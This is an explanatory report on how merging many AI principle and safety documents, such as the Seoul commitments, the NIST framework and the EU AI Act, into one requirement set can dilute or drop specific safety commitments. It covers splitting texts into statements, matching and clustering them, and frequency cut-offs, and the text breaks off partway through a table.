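# What gets lost when many AI principle documents are merged into one requirement set

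## What is being merged, and what it means to lose a safety commitment

An AI principle document is a text in which a government, company, standards body or group of researchers sets out how people should build and use artificial intelligence. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tracks well over a thousand AI policy initiatives, most of them non-binding, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026). Few organisations can work from dozens of such texts at once, so people merge them. They pick the documents that matter to them, remove the repetition and write a single list of requirements, or *merged set*.

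Most of what a merge removes is duplication, which is no loss. But a merge can also remove a specific promise, such as a company's promise to stop work on a model it cannot make safe, or weaken it to a general wish for safe AI, without anyone having decided to do so. Staff and auditors who then work from the merged list have little reason to look back at the originals. The unit to track through a merge is therefore the *commitment*, a statement in a source document that someone will or should do something, or refrain from it.

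### Why organisations merge

Companies merge these documents to reduce duplicate paperwork. Dhiman describes a common pattern in which the security team pursues an international certificate, the engineers adopt an American risk framework and the lawyers read the European statute, each working separately. The company ends up with several overlapping AI system inventories, risk registers and oversight procedures. *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026), which merges the same three texts for transport systems, describes the burden as governance that a company implements once but has to demonstrate three times. Sometimes the company builds the same safeguard several times, and sometimes it repackages one record for each auditor. Merging could save much of this work, since *UGAF-ITS* reduces 154 obligations to 12 controls.

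Standards bodies and governments usually connect their texts with a *crosswalk*, a table that pairs the items of one document with the corresponding items of another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a list, *Crosswalk Documents*, that links its AI framework to texts from Singapore, Japan, Korea and the international standards bodies. NIST warns there that a listing does not imply that either document fully covers the other.

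Merging can protect safety commitments as well as weaken them, and some researchers want it for the sake of safety. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI companies define danger in ways outsiders cannot compare, so a company with weak rules can claim to match a competitor with strict ones. This puts pressure on the stricter company to relax its rules. A common minimum would ease that pressure, as long as companies could still set stricter rules.

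### The source documents

The broadest sources are statements of ethical principle. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which grew out of a conference in California, are twenty-three short principles ranging from research funding to superintelligence. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, revised 2024) was the first intergovernmental AI standard. It is not legally binding but carries political weight. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) is longer and more detailed, and member states apply it voluntarily.

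Standards are more procedural. According to ISO (2023), ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies and processes an organisation uses to govern its AI work, and does not go into the details of particular applications. Auditors can certify an organisation against it. The American counterpart, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is voluntary guidance with no certification. It has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

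The EU AI Act is a law that prohibits some uses of AI and imposes heavy duties on others it classes as high-risk, with fines of up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Dhiman reports that in May 2026 EU negotiators postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Duties on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025.

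The newest sources come from the AI companies. A *frontier safety framework* is a company's published policy on how it will test and limit its most capable models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the core of these policies is a set of if-then commitments, in which the company defines a capability in advance, along with how it will respond if a model reaches it. The policies began as voluntary, but Zhu (2026) notes in *Silent Revision* that California now requires large developers to publish one, and that signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must maintain one.

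A merge across these kinds puts a statute's "shall" next to a company's promise and a conference's "should".

### The parts of a requirement

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a set of voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Paragraph IV ends with a promise that, in the extreme case, a company will not develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the model's risks below the thresholds it has set. This promise has seven parts, and an editor could change any one of them without changing the others.

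| Part | In the Seoul promise | A rewording that alters only this part |
|---|---|---|
| Actor: who? | The companies that signed | "The AI community" |
| Action: does or refrains from what? | Does not develop or deploy | Does not deploy |
| Object: to what? | A frontier model or system | A consumer product |
| Condition: when? | When mitigations cannot keep the risk down | "Where appropriate" |
| Threshold: how much risk? | The limit the company set in advance | "An acceptable level" |
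| Binding force: how firmly? | "Commit", in a voluntary text | "Should consider" |
| Proof: how would an outsider know? | A published safety framework and public reporting on it | None |

Each rewording in the last column changes what a company may do, even though it looks like routine editing. For example, without the word "develop", a company could train the dangerous model and keep it for internal use.

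Zhu, who studied how companies revise their own frameworks, used a similar list. Zhu counts a revision as material if it changes a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, its actor, its strength (from "must" down to "may"), how much the company discloses, or the consequence that follows from a result. Deleting an item listed after "including" is also material, because those items define what the commitment covers, while items after "for example" only illustrate it.

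Thresholds are the hardest part to replace once an editor has removed them, because companies do not measure the same thing. Anterola and colleagues compare two thresholds for cyberattack. OpenAI's "High" level depends on what a model can do, such as automating a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm would result. A model could meet the first threshold without meeting the second. A merged requirement that refers to "significant cyber risk" is consistent with both thresholds but does not specify when either company should act.

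The Seoul promise is itself less firm than it first appears, because each company chooses its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model stays below them. The preamble also allows the companies' approaches to evolve, as long as they explain the changes publicly. This flexibility was already in the source, so a merged requirement that keeps it has not weakened the commitment.

### Five outcomes

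A commitment is *kept* when the merged set contains it with its actor, action, condition, threshold and force intact, though the wording may change. The UK government's press release shortened the Seoul promise to one sentence, which still states who will refrain from what, and when. Proof can go in a separate list, as long as someone maintains it.

A commitment is *diluted* when it is still recognisable but has lost its threshold, condition, actor or binding force. Suppose someone pairs the Seoul promise with a passage in NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) and lets NIST's wording stand for both. NIST advises that where risk is unacceptable, for example because catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should cease until the organisation can manage them. The duty to halt is plainly there. But no company has promised anything, and NIST does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable,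 whereas the Seoul signatories undertook to set out thresholds. (In one respect NIST's sentence reaches further, since it covers every AI system and not only the most capable.)

If the wording comes from UNESCO instead, the promise is *absorbed* into a broader heading, under which an organisation could meet the commitment or ignore it. Under UNESCO's principle on safety and security, unwanted harms and vulnerabilities to attack should be avoided and addressed throughout a system's life. A company that halts a dangerous model satisfies this principle, but one that adds a filter and carries on can argue that it does too. As a rough test, a promise has been absorbed rather than diluted if an organisation could break it and still credibly claim to satisfy the merged requirement, though some cases will be borderline.

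A commitment is *dropped* when a source contains it but nothing in the merged set corresponds to it. For example, the Seoul promise is dropped if the merged list covers only transparency, fairness and privacy.

The last outcome, *absent from the sources*, means that no source document contained the commitment, so merging did not lose it. Neither the OECD's Recommendation nor the Asilomar principles mention whistleblowers, so a merged set built from those two will not mention them either. If UNESCO's Recommendation, which calls for protecting whistleblowers, were also a source, the same omission would be a dropped commitment. Frontier safety frameworks have similar gaps. By METR's count, which Anterola and colleagues cite, eight of twelve company policies contain conditions for halting development; a merged set built from the other four would lack such a condition because its sources did.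 *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded assessment of twelve developers, found many commitments too vague for a reader to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

Whether a merge loses a commitment can also depend on which version of a source it uses. Anthropic's policy once listed cyberattacks as a danger for which it had not yet settled a threshold. Version 3.0, from February 2026, left the category out, so a merge that starts from that version has no cyberattack entry to lose. Such changes are common. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive versions and found that three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Language models did the first coding and Zhu individually reviewed about a third of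 it, so the exact share is somewhat uncertain. Zhu also counted some commitments as relocated because they had left the main policy and remained only in a companion document or a non-binding section. Someone who merges only the main policies will miss those.

### The safety checklist

Anyone who looks for losses has to decide beforehand what to look for, or whatever the merged set contains will seem to be what mattered. The *safety checklist* has twelve items:

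1. Developers test models for dangerous capabilities before release.
2. Developers set risk or capability thresholds in advance.
3. Developers halt when their safeguards fall short.
4. Developers protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft.
5. People can intervene in a system and shut it down.
6. Developers guard against systems that pursue unintended goals.
7. Developers guard against misuse for mass-casualty weapons and cyberattack.
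8. Developers limit AI that improves itself.
9. Independent outsiders evaluate the models.
10. Organisations report serious incidents.
11. Whistleblowers have protection.
12. Developers show restraint in competitive racing.

All twelve appear somewhere in the documents above, but some are stated much more firmly than others. The Seoul text covers the first four. It also touches on the ninth, but companies need to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". The OECD added a passage in 2024 on mechanisms for overriding, repairing or decommissioning a system that risks undue harm. The AI Act has an article on human oversight and another on reporting serious incidents. UNESCO's support for whistleblowers is easy to overlook because it is only a few words in a paragraph on accountability.

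The Asilomar principles are the clearest source for three of the items. Under them, the goals of highly autonomous systems should align with human values, self-improving systems should face strict controls, and development teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Company frameworks have since added detail to some of this, with thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattack and AI that automates AI research. They cover restraint in racing in less detail, but it is still under discussion. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recounts that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow its progress in frontier capabilities. Amodei also promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, which bears on item 9.

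The list reflects a choice to emphasise severe harm from the most capable models and what developers can do about it. Someone with other concerns might have included UNESCO's principle that people should not generally cede life-and-death decisions to AI, or the Asilomar call to avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons.

Ethics commitments can also get lost. UNESCO wants an effective remedy for people who suffer discrimination by an algorithm, and the Asilomar principles would give people a right to access and control the data they generate. A reader would find neither commitment under the one-word headings "fairness" and "privacy". Some ethics content may disappear before any merge begins. In July 2025 the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its framework, which NIST is now revising.

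### The four steps of a merge

To merge the source documents, somebody first splits each one into separate statements. They then match the statements that require nearly the same thing, group the results into themes, and reword each group as one requirement.

The Seoul promise could be lost at any of the four steps. It is the last sentence of a paragraph about company processes, so a person who splits the text by paragraph may never record it as a separate statement. If it is recorded, a matcher may pair it with NIST's milder advice. It may then end up in a large group called "risk management", where most of the other statements concern assessment and documentation. Whoever writes the final requirement has to find one sentence that fits the whole group, and may well choose one about assessment.

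## Splitting documents into statements and deciding which ones match

The first step of a merge is splitting the documents into statements, which researchers call *extraction*. It limits every later step, because nobody can match, group or reword a statement that was never extracted.

### Cutting a text into statements

Nair and Anish (2026), in *From Regulation to Requirements*, used GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, to turn the EU's AI Act and its data protection law, the GDPR, into software requirements. They first removed the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that come before the articles of an EU law, because recitals generally create no binding duties. They then split the rest into numbered paragraphs and kept lettered sub-points with the paragraph above, since a sub-point often makes no sense alone.

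Both choices are sensible for a statute. Removing the opening text works less well for voluntary documents, where no part is legally binding and the preamble can change how firm a promise is. An extractor who skips the Seoul preamble, for example, leaves out the passage that lets the companies' approaches evolve, which makes their promises look firmer than they are.

Compound sentences cause trouble whether the extractor splits them too little or too much. MEASURE 2.6, one of the 72 subcategories in NIST's framework, covers regular safety evaluation, a demonstration that the system is safe, a limit on the remaining risk and the ability to fail safely. An extractor who records all this as one item about safety evaluation may later match it with any sentence about testing, and the limit on risk will be lost. If an extractor splits "do not develop or deploy the model when safeguards fall short"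 into two statements, both need the condition. A statement without it becomes an absolute ban that nobody agreed to, and an editor will probably delete it.

Time also limits how finely people can split a document. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), NIST's guide to comparing cybersecurity and privacy documents, gives the example of a text with 10 high-level concepts, 100 mid-level ones and 1,000 at the lowest level. Mapping all 1,000 may take far more time than is practical.

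The extractor also has to decide which pieces count as requirements. Nair and Anish wanted clauses that describe something a software system must do, and they used GPT-5 to sort the AI Act's 574 clauses by that definition. It agreed with human annotators on 80 per cent of them. Almost all its mistakes (113) were clauses it wrongly included, so it missed very few requirements. The definition excludes much more than the model wrongly did, because it leaves out any duty that falls on people or organisations and implies no software behaviour. Much of the safety checklist consists of such duties, including whistleblower protection, independent evaluation and restraint in racing.

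GPT-5 then wrote 643 requirements from the AI Act clauses, and six requirements engineers, none with formal legal training, rated them from 1 to 5. Completeness averaged 4.45 but correctness only 3.54. The low scores came mainly from clauses with exceptions or conditions and from clauses that grant rights. One GDPR clause, for instance, became an instruction to respect the conditions in two other paragraphs that omitted the conditions themselves. The plain-language explanations accompanying the AI Act requirements scored 4.94 for clarity, so a reader would have little reason to suspect a problem.

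Vague statements drop out too. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents. It could not classify 136 by cause because the documents gave too little detail, and it discarded another 87 that did not fit its definition of a risk. Someone extracting commitments rather than risks will also have to decide what to do with a sentence like "AI should be safe".

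### The NIST halt sentence

NIST's advice to halt when risk is unacceptable (item 3 of the safety checklist) is the clearest example of a safety commitment that extraction can lose. It appears in a single sentence, in a passage on prioritising risks, which says that "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner". The sentence's examples of when to stop are catastrophic risk, serious harm that is about to happen, and serious harm that is already happening.

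The sentence has no number, and people who build crosswalks need something to point to, so they tend to work from the numbered subcategories that NIST lists in tables in the second half of the document. Butt and colleagues included 62 subcategories in their merge for transport systems and none of the prose. They were similarly selective with the AI Act, taking 37 requirements from Articles 8 to 15 and Annex IV. Their merge therefore also omits the duty to report serious incidents, which is in Article 73, although a NIST subcategory on communicating incidents may partly make up for it.

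Leaving out the prose would do no harm if a subcategory repeated the halt sentence, but none does. Six come close.

| Subcategory | What an organisation does under it | What it lacks compared with the halt sentence |
|---|---|---|
| MAP 1.5 | Decides and records how much risk it tolerates | Any consequence for exceeding that level |
| MEASURE 2.6 | Shows that a system it is about to deploy is safe and within its risk tolerance | A halt to development |
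| MANAGE 1.1 | Decides whether development or deployment should proceed | A level of risk at which the answer has to be no |
| MANAGE 1.3 | Plans its response to high-priority risks, and may accept them | A duty to stop |
| MANAGE 2.4 | Is able to deactivate systems that behave inconsistently with their intended use | A halt for systems that work as intended but are too dangerous |
| GOVERN 1.7 | Has procedures for phasing out systems safely | Anything that triggers them |

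An organisation that follows MAP 1.5 and MEASURE 2.6 sets a risk tolerance and shows that a system is within it before deploying. Deploying a system above that tolerance fails MEASURE 2.6, so the commitment to halt deployment survives in a weaker form that depends on the tolerance the organisation chose. The commitment to halt development is absorbed into MANAGE 1.1, which a company can satisfy by considering whether to go on training a dangerous model, even if it decides to continue.

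The sentence differs from the subcategories mostly in layout. NIST wrote it as explanation, and each organisation still judges for itself which risks are unacceptable, which could be a reason to leave it out. But the subcategories are just as voluntary, and NIST cautions that the actions under them do not constitute a checklist. Other unnumbered passages also raise the option of stopping development. NIST's introduction to the map function refers to a "go/no-go decision" on whether to design, develop or deploy a system, and its introduction to the measure function includes removing a system from development among the possible responses. Someone who reads only the tables will find this option once, in MANAGE 1.1, as an open question.

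### Five ways two statements can relate

Once the statements are listed, someone has to decide which ones match. Many published mappings record only that two items are related. Scarfone and colleagues call this a *concept crosswalk* and point out that its users still have to read both documents to learn how the items are related.

Scarfone and colleagues also offer five relations from set theory that are more exact. If A and B are the sets of separate things that two statements require, then A ∩ B is what the statements share, B \ A is what is in B but not in A, and ∅ is the empty set. Scarfone and colleagues define the relations in words, which translate into this notation as follows.

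| Relation | Formal definition | Lost if only A's wording stays | Lost if only B's wording stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A equals B | A = B | Nothing | Nothing |
| A is a subset of B | A ⊂ B | B \ A | Nothing |
| A is a superset of B | A ⊃ B | Nothing | A \ B |
| A intersects with B | A ∩ B, A \ B and B \ A all have members | B \ A | A \ B |
| No relationship | A ∩ B = ∅ | All of B | All of A |

An editor can safely merge two equal statements into one. If one statement is a subset of the other, the editor can keep just the fuller one. If the two intersect, keeping only one loses part of the other, so the editor has to keep both or write a longer statement that covers everything in either. Keeping only the shared part is the worst option, since it loses something from each.

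The Seoul promise and NIST's halt sentence overlap only partly, because the Seoul promise has named signatories and limits set in advance, while NIST's sentence covers every AI system. They share roughly "stop when the risk is too high", a much weaker requirement than either.

Intersecting pairs are probably very common among AI principle documents, because different people wrote them for different purposes. Scarfone and colleagues recommend the set relations mainly where such pairs are few, such as between two versions of the same standard.

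The choice of relation also depends on what the matcher compares. Scarfone and colleagues want the matcher to record whether each relation is based on the statements' wording (syntactic), their meaning (semantic) or the results of carrying them out (functional). Their example is a pair of nearly identical NIST items on managing identities and credentials, one of which has "users" where the other has "individuals". The items intersect if the matcher compares their wording. If the matcher compares their meaning, they are equal when both documents use the two words for the same people, but one is a subset of the other when users are only some of the individuals.

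When comparing safety commitments, what they rule out matters most, because extra words often weaken a promise. "We will not deploy the model unless the board approves" contains the whole of "we will not deploy the model", but it rules out less because it allows deployment with the board's approval. An editor who keeps the longer text to avoid losing anything will keep the weaker promise.

The five relations have no label for statements that contradict each other. Scarfone and colleagues include one, "contrary", but in a separate scheme for recording how one item helps to achieve another. The relations also compare only content. Dhiman argues that most crosswalks pair controls and neglect differences in legal status, whom a document governs and what it treats as a risk, so a mapping can fail without anyone noticing. If a statute and a voluntary guide contained the same sentence, a company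 would still need to know which one a court can enforce.

Some mappings record such details. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* uses the five relations and scores the strength of each match. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) labels its links to 18 frameworks as exact, close, broad, narrow or related, and separates links to laws and certifiable standards from links to softer guidance. But anyone can turn a detailed mapping into a plain crosswalk by deleting these labels, and the plain version will not show that they existed.

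### When names mislead

Matchers make two kinds of naming error. They treat two things as the same because the things share a name, which psychologists call the jingle fallacy, or they treat one thing as two because it has two names, the jangle fallacy. Slattery and colleagues describe both as problems in the AI risk literature. "Privacy", for example, can mean that a model does not leak sensitive data from its training, or that people are free from government surveillance.

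Both errors are easy to make with the words "safety", "security" and "robustness". By NIST's definitions, a safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. A secure system protects its confidentiality, integrity and availability against unauthorised access, and a robust one maintains its performance in varied circumstances. A model can be robust and secure without being safe, for example if it gives accurate instructions for making a pathogen however the user phrases the question and its developer guards it well against theft.

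A shared heading can therefore hide a jingle error. NIST's examples of common security concerns include both the theft of models and inputs designed to fool them. One document's "security" requirement may be about protecting model weights from theft (item 4 of the checklist), while another's is about filtering what users type. If a matcher treats them as equivalent, the merged list loses one of the two commitments. Terms such as "red teaming" and "risk management" cause the same problem in documents about advanced AI.

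The commitment on human control (item 5) is more prone to jangle errors. The OECD refers to overriding, repairing or decommissioning a system, while NIST writes "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" in one place and "shut down" in another. Someone who matches statements by wording could list these as several commitments. The repetition does little harm, but each entry would appear in only a few documents, so an editor may later drop a widely shared commitment because it looks rare.

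### Similarity scores and chained matches

When there are hundreds of statements, people often use software to compare them. The software gives each pair a similarity score, often between 0 and 1, and counts the pair as a match if the score reaches a threshold. It then sorts the matching statements into groups. The simplest rule, which statisticians call *single linkage*, puts A, B and C in one group if A matches B and B matches C, even if A and C have little in common.

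Suppose a merge contains these four statements:

- A: Halt development if the risk exceeds a limit set in advance.
- B: Decide before deployment whether the risk is acceptable.
- C: Assess and document the risks before deployment.
- D: Publish documentation for every deployed system.

The scores below are invented, but the pattern is an ordinary one, in which each statement resembles its neighbours.

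| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.74 | – | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.48 | 0.78 | – | 0.72 |
| D | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.72 | – |

With a threshold of 0.70, A matches B, B matches C and C matches D. Chaining these matches puts all four statements in one group, even though A and D score only 0.21. If the editor then picks the statement most similar to the others, the choice is C, with an average score of 0.66, compared with 0.48 for A. The merged requirement becomes "assess and document the risks before deployment", which omits the halt.

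A stricter rule, *complete linkage*, adds a statement to a group only if it matches every member. B and C still join, but A stays out because it scores 0.48 with C, and D stays out because it scores 0.40 with B. The halt in A remains a separate requirement, but the list now has three items instead of one. Raising the threshold while still chaining would also keep the halt separate, but only above 0.74. At 0.73, D would leave the group and the halt would still be merged with B and C.

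Chaining goes wrong because not every set relation is transitive. If A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C, and the same holds for subsets. It does not hold for intersection, because B can share one thing with A and something different with C. A plain crosswalk does not record the type of each match, so software cannot use it to restrict chaining to equal pairs.

Some compliance software already works by chaining. In *The Amplifier Effect*, Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) examined two EU-funded platforms, which they describe as their own. The platforms help small companies comply with several sets of cybersecurity rules at once. When a user answers one question, the software copies the answer and the evidence to every question linked to it, directly or through other questions.

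Their worked example is a chain of four questions. The first is whether the company's risk assessment covers known vulnerabilities, the next two are about managing vulnerabilities, and the last is whether the company's products reach the market free of known exploitable ones. A company could truthfully answer yes to the first question while selling a product with a flaw it knows about, and the software would record a yes to the last question too. Kekatos and colleagues estimate that if each question has an average of three links to each of the other frameworks, a company working with four frameworks would support about ten compliance claims with a single answer (1 + 3 × 3). They calculated this from the design and did not study real users. Both platforms also have an AI assistant that proposes new links, and every proposal a user accepts makes the groups larger.

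### How accurately language models match clauses

A language model can read both statements instead of counting shared words, which ought to help. Word counting is certainly a poor method. Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues (2026), in *AspisAI*, mapped 26 requirements from four cybersecurity and privacy texts by hand and then tried to recover their mappings by keyword. The result was an F1 score of about 0.30. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the true cases a method finds with how many of its finds are correct.)

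Their hand-made mappings are not a firm standard either. When they checked seven mappings against NIST's published references, four agreed exactly and three pointed to a different control in the same family. A model that reproduced NIST's references perfectly would have looked wrong in those three cases. A language model can also propose matches, but the system accepts a match only if it is consistent with NIST's references. This excludes invented matches, but also any correct ones that NIST has not listed.

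*AIReg-Bench* (2025) tested a related task, judging whether a company's documentation complies with articles of the AI Act. Ten language models gave ratings from 1 to 5, which exactly matched the median human expert's rating in 38 to 60 per cent of cases. OpenAI's o3 mini was too generous in 54 per cent of cases and too strict in fewer than 2 per cent, while the larger o3 was too strict in 41 per cent. Reducing the ratings to yes or no hides much of this disagreement. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best F1 score on the yes-or-no question (0.91) but gave the experts' exact rating only 42 per cent of the time. Asking a model only whether two clauses match may similarly overstate how closely it agrees with experts.

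Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested matching itself in *RegDivergence-101*. They collected 101 pairs of requirements for drug companies, each with one text from the American regulator and one from the European. They labelled a pair *agree* if both regulators require substantively the same thing, with the same threshold, scope and force; *diverge* if the requirements conflict; and *silent* if one regulator does not address a point that the other regulates. They then compared four methods.

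| Method | F1, average of the three labels | F1 on "diverge" | F1 on "silent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (a small Anthropic model), reading both texts | 0.830 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, comparing structured summaries | 0.663 | 0.586 | 0.640 |
| Shared words plus fixed rules | 0.511 | 0.466 | 0.334 |
| A small model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 0.233 | 0.383 | 0.025 |

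The method based on shared words failed where the regulators used the same vocabulary with different numbers. In one pair on bowel disease, the American text gave a modified Mayo score (a measure of severity) of 5 to 9, and the European text gave a full Mayo score of 9 to 12.

The weaker result for structured summaries matters for merging because an extractor also summarises first. In that version, Claude reduced each text to its subject, level of obligation, requirement and conditions before comparing the two. For gene therapies, the American regulator recommends 15 years of follow-up, while the European one decides the length case by case. The summaries lost the 15-year threshold and recorded both texts as "recommended", so Claude labelled the pair as agreeing. When it read the full texts, it labelled the pair correctly.

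Merging principle documents is harder than this test in some respects. Wu and colleagues supplied pairs that were already on the same topic and excluded those written at different levels of detail. Someone merging AI documents has to find the related statements first, and will often be comparing a one-line principle with a page of procedure. The sample is small, with a margin of error from 0.75 to 0.91 on the best result, and neither of its two labellers has formal credentials in drug regulation. Current models would probably do better than Haiku 4.5, but a stronger model can't restore a threshold that an extractor has removed.

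The "silent" label matters most for rare safety commitments, because a promise that appears in only one document has no true match. Without that label, a method will tend to match the promise to an unrelated statement. The model that judged whether one sentence follows from another had no "silent" category and almost never identified pairs where one document was silent. Claude did much better after Wu and colleagues defined the category in its instructions. But they treat even their own "silent" labels as provisional, since each depends on a search of everything the other regulator has published. Someone who looked for a duty to halt only in NIST's numbered tables would wrongly label NIST silent, because the duty appears in the sentence on page 8.

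## Grouping statements into themes, and what happens to the rare ones

Matching similar statements produces some large groups and leaves a few statements unmatched. Someone then has to sort them all into themes, such as "transparency" or "risk management", and decide whether a statement found in only one or two documents gets its own place.

Researchers in education and health have worked on the same problem since the 1980s, when they wanted to combine interview studies, whose findings are sentences and can't be averaged. Their methods are known as *meta-synthesis*, the qualitative branch of *evidence synthesis*, which combines findings or statements from many documents by explicit rules. The methods differ a good deal in how they treat disagreement and findings that only one study reports, so the choice of method affects whether a rare safety commitment stays in the merged set.

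### Methods that group by meaning

George Noblit and Dwight Hare set out the oldest of these methods, *meta-ethnography*, in a book of 1988. The researcher lists the key concepts of each study and translates them into one another, which means recognising the same idea behind different words. What comes next depends on how the studies relate:

- If they describe similar things, the translation itself is most of the result (*reciprocal translation*).
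- If they contradict each other, the researcher sets out the contradiction and tries to explain it (*refutational synthesis*).
- If they cover different parts of a larger subject, the researcher assembles the parts into a *line of argument* about the whole.

AI documents contain examples of all of these. NIST's advice to cease development and the Seoul promise not to develop translate into each other fairly well, although their conditions differ. A document that encourages developers to publish model weights contradicts one that tells them to keep weights secret. In a refutational synthesis, a reviewer would keep both and look for an explanation, for instance that one concerns small research models and the other the most capable ones. An editor who needs a single sentence is more likely to write "share models responsibly", which doesn't commit anyone to either policy.

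A line of argument is the most useful of the three for rare commitments. Suppose one document requires tests for dangerous capabilities, another requires thresholds, and a single third document requires developers to halt when a model crosses a threshold they cannot manage. Together these form a procedure, and the halt is worth keeping however few documents contain it, because without it the tests and thresholds don't lead to any action.

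*Methods for the thematic synthesis of qualitative research in systematic reviews* (Thomas and Harden, 2008) presents a method developed for reviews that inform public policy. Its example combines eight studies of what children think about healthy eating. Three reviewers independently labelled every line of the findings, which produced 36 codes, and then grouped the codes into 12 descriptive themes that stayed close to the original studies. Finally, they used those themes to answer the health department's question, and arrived at six analytical themes. One was that children do not see it as their role to be interested in health. The reviewers inferred from this that promoting fruit as tasty might work better than promoting it as healthy, which none of the eight studies had recommended.

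In a merge of requirements, that last stage would produce commitments that no source contains. An editor who finds thresholds in one document and outside evaluation in another might write that outside evaluators should approve the thresholds. That may be a good idea, but readers of the merged set need to know that no company has promised it.

Thomas and Harden suggest that the result of such a synthesis will not change if ten studies rather than five contain the same concept. It depends instead on the range of concepts, their context and whether the studies agree. A researcher might therefore look for studies that contradict the emerging picture. By this reasoning, a merge that already includes five documents on transparency gains little from a sixth, but a good deal from the first document that mentions whistleblowers.

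They also gave most sentences several codes and put some findings under more than one heading. The same practice would help with the Seoul promise, which covers thresholds, halting and company governance. If an editor must file it under one heading and picks governance, whoever later drafts the halting requirement will not have it in front of them.

*Best-fit framework synthesis* is faster because the themes exist before the work starts. In *A worked example of "best fit" framework synthesis*, Carroll, Booth and Cooper (2011) reviewed what adults think about taking aspirin, vitamins and similar agents to prevent bowel cancer. They found a published model of women's attitudes to vitamins, which did not quite match their subject, and used its 14 themes to code 20 papers. They separately analysed the material that fitted none of these themes and derived new ones from it, including the role of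 age, gender and the physical properties of the pills. Two of the original themes, on cost and access, attracted very little material, perhaps because the model came from a low-income country in South America and most of the papers did not.

In *“Best fit” framework synthesis*, Carroll, Booth and colleagues (2013) made the procedure stricter for a review of employees' views on giving up smoking. They defined each theme, because the earlier work had suggested that reviewers would otherwise interpret the same theme name differently. Two reviewers then coded the studies independently, and both could propose new themes for evidence that did not fit.

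This method gives a rare statement a decent chance of being kept, provided the person coding it acknowledges that it does not fit the starting themes. That happens less often when the themes are broader. If "safety" is a theme with no definition, the duty to halt never counts as a misfit, so it can be absorbed into that theme even when everyone follows the method.

### Counting how often a finding appears

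Margarete Sandelowski and Julie Barroso's *qualitative metasummary* works by counting. The researcher extracts findings from every study, reduces them to a list of distinct findings, and builds a table of which study contains which. Two figures come out of the table:

Frequency effect size of a finding = number of studies that contain the finding ÷ total number of studies

Intensity effect size of a study = number of findings in the study ÷ total number of distinct findings

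*Donors and Recipients of Living Kidney Donation*, a metasummary of 15 studies with 54 distinct findings, shows how frequency and intensity work. Seven of the studies reported that the decision to donate had been altruistic and natural, so that finding has a frequency of 7/15, or 46.7 per cent. One study contained 18 of the 54 findings, so its intensity is 18/54, or 33.3 per cent. In a merge of AI documents, frequency would be the share of documents that contain a given commitment, and intensity would be the share of all the commitments that a single document contains.

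The formula gives each document equal weight, which is less neutral for policy documents than for studies. The Seoul commitments have sixteen signatories but count as one document. If each company had published the same text separately, it would count sixteen times. Other ways of counting exist. *Quantitizing findings from qualitative studies for integration in mixed methods reviewing* discusses five reviews that each used a different method to turn qualitative findings into numbers. One counted the participants behind each finding, and another labelled every study as supporting a relationship, contradicting it or neutral.

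A *frequency cut-off* is the share of source documents in which a commitment must appear to enter the merged set. Health researchers use cut-offs more mildly, to highlight common findings. The protocol for a 2026 review, *Information sharing between family and friend carers of older adults*, mentions cut-offs of more than 10 or more than 20 per cent for this purpose. According to the protocol, a finding from only one or two studies may be specific to a particular context, but it is still a finding. *Honoring the voices of bereaved caregivers* reports a similar caution from Sandelowski and Barroso, that the numbers have no meaning on their own and only show how common a finding is relative to the others. An editor who deletes every commitment below the cut-off is using the number for a purpose its inventors did not claim for it.

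### The choice of documents

How often a theme appears depends on which documents are in the collection, or *corpus*. Suppose an editor collects 60 AI documents, 50 of them general statements of ethics and 10 about the safety of advanced AI, and sets a cut-off of 20 per cent.

| Commitment | Found in the 50 ethics documents | Found in the 10 safety documents | Frequency in all 60 | Frequency in the safety documents alone |
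|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain decisions to the people they affect | 45 | 6 | 85% | 60% |
| Prevent discrimination | 42 | 1 | 72% | 10% |
| Halt when safeguards fall short | 1 | 5 | 10% | 50% |

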